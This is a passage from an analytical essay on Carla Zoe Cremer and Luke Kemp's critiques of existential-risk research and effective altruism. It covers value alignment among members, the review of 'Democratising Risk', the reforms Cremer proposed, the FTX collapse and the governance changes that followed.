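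The charge of fatalism was also too broad. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that humanity will eventually gain all important basic capabilities if development does not cease, but leaves open whether development could stop. One commenter reported regularly seeing proposals within EA to stop or regulate AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, depicts AI taking over innovation from people. MIRI nevertheless campaigns for an international halt to AI development, so people can be fatalistic about what a technology would do and still believe that it need not be built.

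Cremer and Kemp thought the field had dismissed the option of slowing AI development, but by 2026 it had powerful supporters. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the improvement of AI models. Ferguson observes that nearly everyone suddenly agreed, and considers such agreement a bad sign. Nobody has yet shown that rival companies and countries can carry out a slowdown.

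### Emergency powers

High stakes can also make extreme measures look reasonable. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to threats with emergency powers that strengthen their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Earlier, the threat of sudden nuclear war had led it to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters under governments that used more emergency provisions, after allowing for each disaster's size and severity. The provisions may not have caused the additional deaths, since these governments may have differed in other ways.

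Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could by default devastate civilisation. Bostrom discusses constant surveillance as a protection, with citizens wearing "freedom tags" fitted with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could use the argument.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that the proposal applies only if such an invention is possible, and that philosophers should be free to explore unpleasant conclusions. One commenter found it inconsistent to object to this while also criticising the field for secrecy. Cremer and Kemp had answered part of this in a note to the preprint. They said the argument was more than a private thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views.

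Cremer and Kemp accept that any approach to catastrophe can lead to emergency rule, but argue that the techno-utopian approach makes this worse because almost any sacrifice today looks small compared with $10^{16}$ future lives. The logic is sound, but their historical cases involve terrorism and nuclear weapons, and they give no example of a government that justified emergency powers by appealing to the far future.

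### Better judgement or a fairer say?

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes and probability of extinction separately from the ethical questions of why extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are good. They also want researchers to state their assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people with other backgrounds and values. In their view, assemblies of ordinary citizens should deliberate on the field's policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

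Cremer and Kemp argue for democracy partly because they think it produces better decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. But Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone is trying to maximise the same thing. It may suit a question such as how a pandemic would spread, but not how much freedom to give up to prevent one, where, by Cremer and Kemp's own account, people want different things.

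They also point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Those findings compare democratic states with undemocratic ones, and both kinds employ experts, so the findings are weak evidence about whether a citizens' assembly would rank risks better than a panel of specialists.

*Technocracy vs populism*, a forum post about the paper, concludes that more populist decision-making lowers expected value on average. But people must agree on what is valuable before they can calculate expected value, so the post cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about that.

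The other argument is that decisions about risk are legitimate only if the people who will bear the risk have a say, even if they are no wiser than the experts. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply the same principle to climate change in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, where they call for legitimate and democratic governance of extreme climate risks. AI developers face a similar choice over the principles their systems should follow, which they can take from moral theory or from the people affected. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that procedures for consulting the public may be democratic in name only.

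Future people are a problem for this argument, because they would bear many of the risks but cannot vote. The commenter who defended specialisation argued that a field that ignores longtermism is also undemocratic, since it favours the living. Cremer and Kemp expect democracy to act as a fail-safe because voters will reject catastrophes that could kill them, but that self-interest offers little protection against a danger two centuries away. But strong longtermists have no mandate from future people either, and claiming to speak for them does not entitle a small group to overrule everyone else.

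The argument that democracy makes decisions more legitimate is therefore stronger than the argument that it improves judgement. The legitimacy argument applies to policies that put the public at risk, but it gives no reason to settle research questions by vote. Hong and Page's work offers some support for including a wider mix of people in research, which is a much more modest reform.

### The 2024 version and Kemp's later work

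The 2024 chapter makes almost the same argument as the preprint. Cremer and Kemp added a list of highlights and changed their definition of "existential ethics", the study of which kinds of society are good. The 2021 definition focused on comparing possible futures and their relation to human potential, while the 2024 definition explicitly includes how to organise societies now. They kept the citation counts from May 2021 and did not add an argument for preferring bans to differential development or a way to represent future people.

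Kemp developed the political side of the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse. "Goliath" is Kemp's name for a society built on hierarchies of dominance. *Democratising Risk* warned of a small group defining catastrophe for everyone, while the book treats concentrated power as itself a cause of catastrophe. The summary of Kemp's interview with El Podcast describes how concentrated wealth, surveillance and arms races erode democracy and raise the risk of global disaster. It mentions remedies such as curbing the power of the rich and regulating AI and nuclear weapons.

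Otchere (2026), in *‘Goliath's Curse’*, accepts the historical importance of Goliaths but considers Kemp's account of how states arose debatable. According to the review's headline, Kemp's book "offers no way forward".

Some of the people Cremer and Kemp criticised now share their concern for democracy. One is William MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* they listed among the books shaped by the techno-utopian approach. In October 2025, he was the guest on Novara Media's *Democracy Is Under Massive Threat From AI*.

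## What did Cremer want effective altruism to change, and what happened?

Cremer's early criticism of effective altruism was about how members choose their colleagues, leaders and grants. It led to a list of reforms that Cremer took to William MacAskill in February 2022, nine months before the companies of one of the movement's largest donors collapsed.

### The case against value-alignment

In July 2020, Cremer published *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* on EA's online forum. Members often used "value-aligned", a term unrelated to AI alignment, to describe people they wanted to hire or fund, but Cremer found no concise definition of it in the central organisations' publications. Cremer thought that in practice it meant sharing enough of the members' usual views and habits, including their ethics, research priorities, diet and reading.

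Cremer accepted that agreement is useful. A team that never has to argue about its methods gets more done, so people who want the most good for their money naturally prefer colleagues who think as they do. But effective altruists were also trying to answer very uncertain questions about humanity's future, so they were bound to make mistakes, and people who share assumptions are bad at noticing each other's mistakes.

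Cremer thought hierarchy made this worse, even if nobody had bad intentions. A few central organisations gave out money, advised members where to donate and sent representatives to a selective leaders' forum. Staff moved between organisations that made grants and organisations that received them. Members admired the leaders for their intelligence and deferred to them. Members puzzled by a leader's decision could not easily tell whether the leader was wrong or they had misunderstood, and they risked looking slow if they objected. Small disagreements were welcome, and reassured everyone that the movement could criticise itself. Leaders funded people who thought like them, and people who did not fit in left, so members became more alike.

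Cremer had some survey evidence that effective altruists think alike. In 2015, 69% of them favoured consequentialism, and in 2019 81% did, compared with about a quarter of philosophers. But the surveys don't show that hierarchy caused this agreement. As one reader replied, a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract consequentialists anyway. Cremer based the rest of the case on personal experience between 2015 and 2020, and admitted not knowing how strongly the mechanism operated.

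Cremer first publicly described a more specific piece of evidence in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, a January 2023 essay for Vox. In 2019, somebody had leaked Cremer a draft scoring system from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main coordinating body. Staff were to use the system, called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), to score people who attended conferences. The draft had entries for IQ and for being "value-aligned". Candidates earned points for IQ only if it was above 120, and work on global poverty or climate change scored low. The person behind PELTIV told Cremer that CEA had dropped it and agreed that the community should know about it, but according to Cremer nobody ever told them. The discarded draft shows that some staff had tried to score value-alignment, but it is poor evidence of how CEA actually treated people.

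Many readers of the 2020 essay agreed that the movement was too insular and trusted its own amateurs too much. One disputed the premise that effective altruists were deciding humanity's future, and saw them as more like an interest group for future people, which could reasonably put efficiency first. Another thought that a young movement should begin with strong agreement and allow more disagreement later, since it is much harder to build agreement afterward. Cremer had named a dozen admired figures, all men, and readers suggested several women. Cremer accepted that some women belonged on the list but doubted there were enough to change the balance.

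Cremer made two modest requests: that members work out how much agreement is useful, and that they be more open about how little they know. The essay became one of the forum's most-read pieces that year, but nothing changed, according to Kinstler (2022), in *The good delusion*, an article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. Kinstler also reports that Cremer had by then stopped identifying as an effective altruist. Cremer had been a public face of the movement in Germany, but claims in the Vox essay never to have accepted the label.

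### Twenty-eight versions of a paper

Cremer also complained about how colleagues had treated *Democratising Risk*. When she and Kemp published the paper in December 2021, they posted an account of its review. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the paper went through 28 versions. Many reviewers had been helpful and fair. Others, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication because they feared that criticising central figures would cost Cremer, Kemp and their institutions money from EA funders such as Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped create. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

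The funders replied in the same discussion. One grantmaker wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any of his funding decisions. Another said that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds, offered to pay for similar critiques. MacAskill, who was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, apologised for what the two had gone through and also offered to fund critical work.

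These replies do not contradict the account. Cremer and Kemp had written that they did not know whether the fears were justified, and they complained that senior people had acted on them. A former CEA employee did point out that Open Philanthropy's public list of grants included none to Kemp's institute in Cambridge, so there was no funding there to cut. Cremer's institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, was more exposed because Open Philanthropy had given it $7.6 million since 2017, by Kinstler's count.

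Outsiders cannot check how hard the reviewers pushed. Cremer and Kemp named none of them, and one reader asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant in practice. The same reader thought the paper had drawn hostility because it was badly argued: it covered too many topics and didn't pay enough attention to obvious objections. Cremer answered that nobody asked orthodox papers in the field to rebut every possible objection, which may be true, but the reader had asked the paper to address only the most obvious ones.

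Some readers later also questioned Cremer's account because the project had begun as a draft by Kemp and Émile Torres, a former effective altruist who had become a fierce opponent of longtermism. Cremer joined in December 2020. On the forum, as CarlaZoeC, Cremer explained that the three had parted because Torres wanted to turn people against EA, while Cremer wanted a discussion inside it. Torres had also published much of the early material separately. Cremer admitted that Torres's reputation among effective altruists was one factor in the decision, but said the reviewers described in the December post had seen a completely different paper and never raised Torres's involvement in writing it. If so, Torres's role does not explain their reaction. The decision to part still shows that Cremer was carefully managing the paper's reception and expected effective altruists to judge an argument partly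 by who made it.

### The reforms Cremer proposed

Cremer sorted the proposals into two lists in *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft written for funders with advice from Kemp. The first list contained ideas that Cremer was fairly sure about and wanted someone to work on full time. The draft gives few of the reasons, but most of them are in Cremer's essays.

| Proposal | What Cremer hoped to prevent |
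|---|---|
| Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers | Members keeping quiet about misconduct because they fear losing funding or standing |
| Public lists of each organisation's funders, and full reports of conflicts of interest in grant-making | Hidden favours among people who move between funders and the groups they fund |
| A 50% cut within five years in each organisation's reliance on EA money | Work that persuades only fellow members, and dependence on a few donors |
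| Collective funding decisions within five years | A few people taking large risks on everyone's behalf |
| Conference debates with outside critics and little-known members, in place of friendly interviews with leaders | Deference to admired individuals |
| Openness about who gets into conferences and the leaders' forum, and why | Leaders quietly selecting people who agree with them |
| A yearly vote on members' worries, with a central organisation promising beforehand to address the top ones | Leaders welcoming criticism and then ignoring it |

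Collective funding was the most radical of these, and Cremer wanted to start small. Organisers would pick a cause where mistakes could do little damage, divide some money into small pots and use a different decision procedure for each. Every procedure would have a public discussion followed by a vote, and experts in the subject would always take part. Depending on the decision, the voters might be a few experts and a random sample of members, or anyone. In a parallel trial, a random sample of effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

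The second list held ideas that Cremer thought worth investigating first. One was to stop directors and chief executives from deciding on strategy, funding and hiring. Another was a "counter foundation" to pay for investigative journalism and hostile research on EA and other philanthropy. The foundation would have independent staff and a guaranteed minimum budget tied to EA's other spending. Cremer also suggested giving good journalists full access to EA institutions.

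### The meeting with MacAskill

Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office in February 2022 arguing for these measures. A follow-up email set out the steps needed to test decentralised grant-making. Cremer offered to advise but wanted somebody else to run the project. By Cremer's account, MacAskill was busy and passed the email to his team, but nobody wrote back.

Kinstler reports that MacAskill told Cremer he wanted to support more critical work, but seemed to think that existing ways of raising and distributing money were rigorous enough. MacAskill disputes this and told Kinstler that he favoured "increasing donor diversity". But wanting more donors is compatible with seeing no need to change how the current ones decide, and MacAskill's published answer does not mention collective grant-making.

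Effective altruists then held a contest for criticism of the movement. It fits MacAskill's public offer, and it gave critics money and readers. But Cremer had asked for rules that would oblige leaders to respond, and a contest lets them award a prize without acting on the criticism. She later wrote that effective altruists had congratulated themselves on the competition and changed nothing that mattered.

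### Alameda and FTX

Cremer had met Sam Bankman-Fried, the man at the centre of the movement's worst scandal, in 2018, four years before it broke. Cremer was finishing a biology degree when a senior effective altruist suggested that Cremer move across the Atlantic, trade cryptocurrency and give the profits to good causes. Cremer accepted a flight to Oxford to interview with Bankman-Fried's new trading firm, Alameda Research. All the candidates were effective altruists. Cremer remembers confused explanations, interviewers who left to nap or discuss the candidates, and no questions about the candidates themselves. By halfway through the day, Cremer had lost interest in the job.

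Cremer came away with a bad impression of an employer, but does not claim to have detected fraud. The story matters more for what it shows about how the movement recruited people. Cremer was still a student, and people Cremer looked up to were saying that education could wait.

Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of EA's largest donors. His FTX Future Fund, whose team included MacAskill, put more than $130 million into the movement in 2022. That November, FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it emerged that it had lent Alameda billions of dollars of its customers' money. MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund team resigned and condemned any deception. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

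### What the Vox essay blames

In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer faults effective altruists because they "refus[ed] to put enough effort into constructing an environment" where misjudging someone would do little harm. Cremer argues that they trusted good intentions when they should have built institutions that check people whatever their intentions. Cremer does not blame them for misjudging Bankman-Fried's character, since anyone can be wrong about a person. Nor does Cremer treat longtermism or utilitarianism as the root of the disaster, although many other critics did.

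The essay only partly defends longtermism. Cremer argues that trying to maximise "impact" is dangerous when nobody can be sure which direction is good, because people who move fast in a bad direction do more damage before they find out. Predictions about the far future make this worse, since neither the forecasters nor their donors will live to see whether the predictions were right.

Cremer also claims that incentives for whistleblowers and democratic grant-making would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried. This is the weakest part of the essay, because the fraud took place inside a private company, and a more open grant committee at a charity would not have seen FTX's accounts. FTX's philanthropists had already tried one form of decentralisation, giving outside "regrantors" money to distribute as they saw fit. Cremer approved of the idea, but it did nothing to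 reveal where Bankman-Fried's money came from.

Cremer largely conceded the point in the discussion under *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, a forum post written after the collapse that called for adopting many of Cremer's reforms. Cremer wrote that the reforms had been good ideas before FTX, that FTX had not proved them right, and that they would have lowered the risk without removing it. Some organisations had reportedly turned down FTX money without saying why, and people planning their careers around FTX grants would have liked to know. That is a persuasive argument for openness, and it doesn't depend on anyone having uncovered the fraud. FTX provides much weaker support for voting on grants, because voters might have been more cautious about the money or as dazzled as everybody else.

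Cremer also warns in the essay that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, reported its conflicts of interest thoroughly, yet its managers got round the rules. She therefore wanted more than ordinary corporate controls. She called on Open Philanthropy to fund a research organisation that would compare ways of making decisions, with local EA groups running the experiments. For instance, student groups could hold online deliberations, and a think tank could run citizens' assemblies on the risks of automation.

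Other readers objected to Cremer's tone and to the demand behind the reforms. Cremer argued that a movement claiming to manage risks for all humanity owes outsiders an explanation of who controls its money. One commenter thought this punished people for trying to help, because nobody demands the same of people who do nothing. He compared it to stopping Frodo on the way to Mount Doom to ask about his decision procedures. Cremer answered, "given what I know about EA, I would not entrust it with the ring." Another reader gave the better reply that people whom a movement might harm have standing to question it, and after FTX such harm was no longer hypothetical.

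Cremer also called the idea that MacAskill alone was to blame "ridiculous" and reported arguing against it in several interviews. But Cremer thought MacAskill could easily have delegated the work and had said only after the collapse that he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority. A reader commenting on Griffes's (2023) link to *How effective altruists ignored risk* found the essay's concerns legitimate but regretted "a few potshots", and hoped Cremer would not give up on the movement altogether.

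### Which reforms went ahead

The clearest changes came at Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that had housed CEA and the careers service 80,000 Hours. The charity regulator for England and Wales had opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity after FTX failed. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the American charity, described the reforms in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). Longterm Wiki's summary of his post lists new chief executives, restructured boards, tighter financial controls, better checks on donors and other partners, and policies for whistleblowers. Robinson concluded that EA organisations seriously underrate governance problems.

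Whistleblowing policies were near the top of Cremer's list, and the other changes are close to what Cremer called "absolutely standard measures" against misconduct. But it would be hard to credit Cremer with these changes, because a bankrupt donor and a regulator's inquiry would have pushed almost any charity to make similar ones.

Elsewhere, reform was studied more than it was carried out. In 2023, Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy ran a project on reform. They reported that Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including experts on whistleblowing, and that Donald compiled a long list of suggestions from the forum. *Further possible projects on EA reform* lists work that remained to be done, including a team to investigate serious misconduct and vet donors, the safeguard most directly relevant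 to FTX.

According to the same list, one reason investigations were difficult was that everyone's lawyers would have told them not to talk. MacAskill's experience supports this. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he recalls that he drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, but his lawyers strongly opposed his speaking in public. Their advice may have been prudent for him, but it kept members from learning what their leaders had known, and whistleblower protection would not have changed that.

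Cremer's proposals to redistribute power got the least response. None of the changes at Effective Ventures gives ordinary members a vote on grants or takes decisions away from chief executives. In *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform*, written a few months after the collapse, a forum member suggested paying someone to develop such ideas. The member argued that if the ideas were bad, a detailed plan would expose their weaknesses, and the movement would no longer seem to have dismissed them without considering them. This was close to Cremer's original request for a full-time member of staff.

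Cremer also never quite overcame a practical obstacle. Most of the large funders are private foundations. A reader asked in 2021 who could break them up, and the answer is unclear. Members can press a foundation to publish its reasons, but they have no claim on its money. Cremer's small experiments avoid this problem because a single willing donor could pay for them.

Cremer asked for funding to be less concentrated, but it became more concentrated afterwards. Kinstler reported that Open Philanthropy gave CEA more than $35 million and 80,000 Hours more than $10 million between 2017 and late 2022. FTX's collapse then removed the main alternative source of large grants, leaving EA organisations more dependent on Moskovitz's fortune. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it tried to attract other donors. If it succeeds, the money will come from more people,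 but the same staff will still advise them on where to give it.
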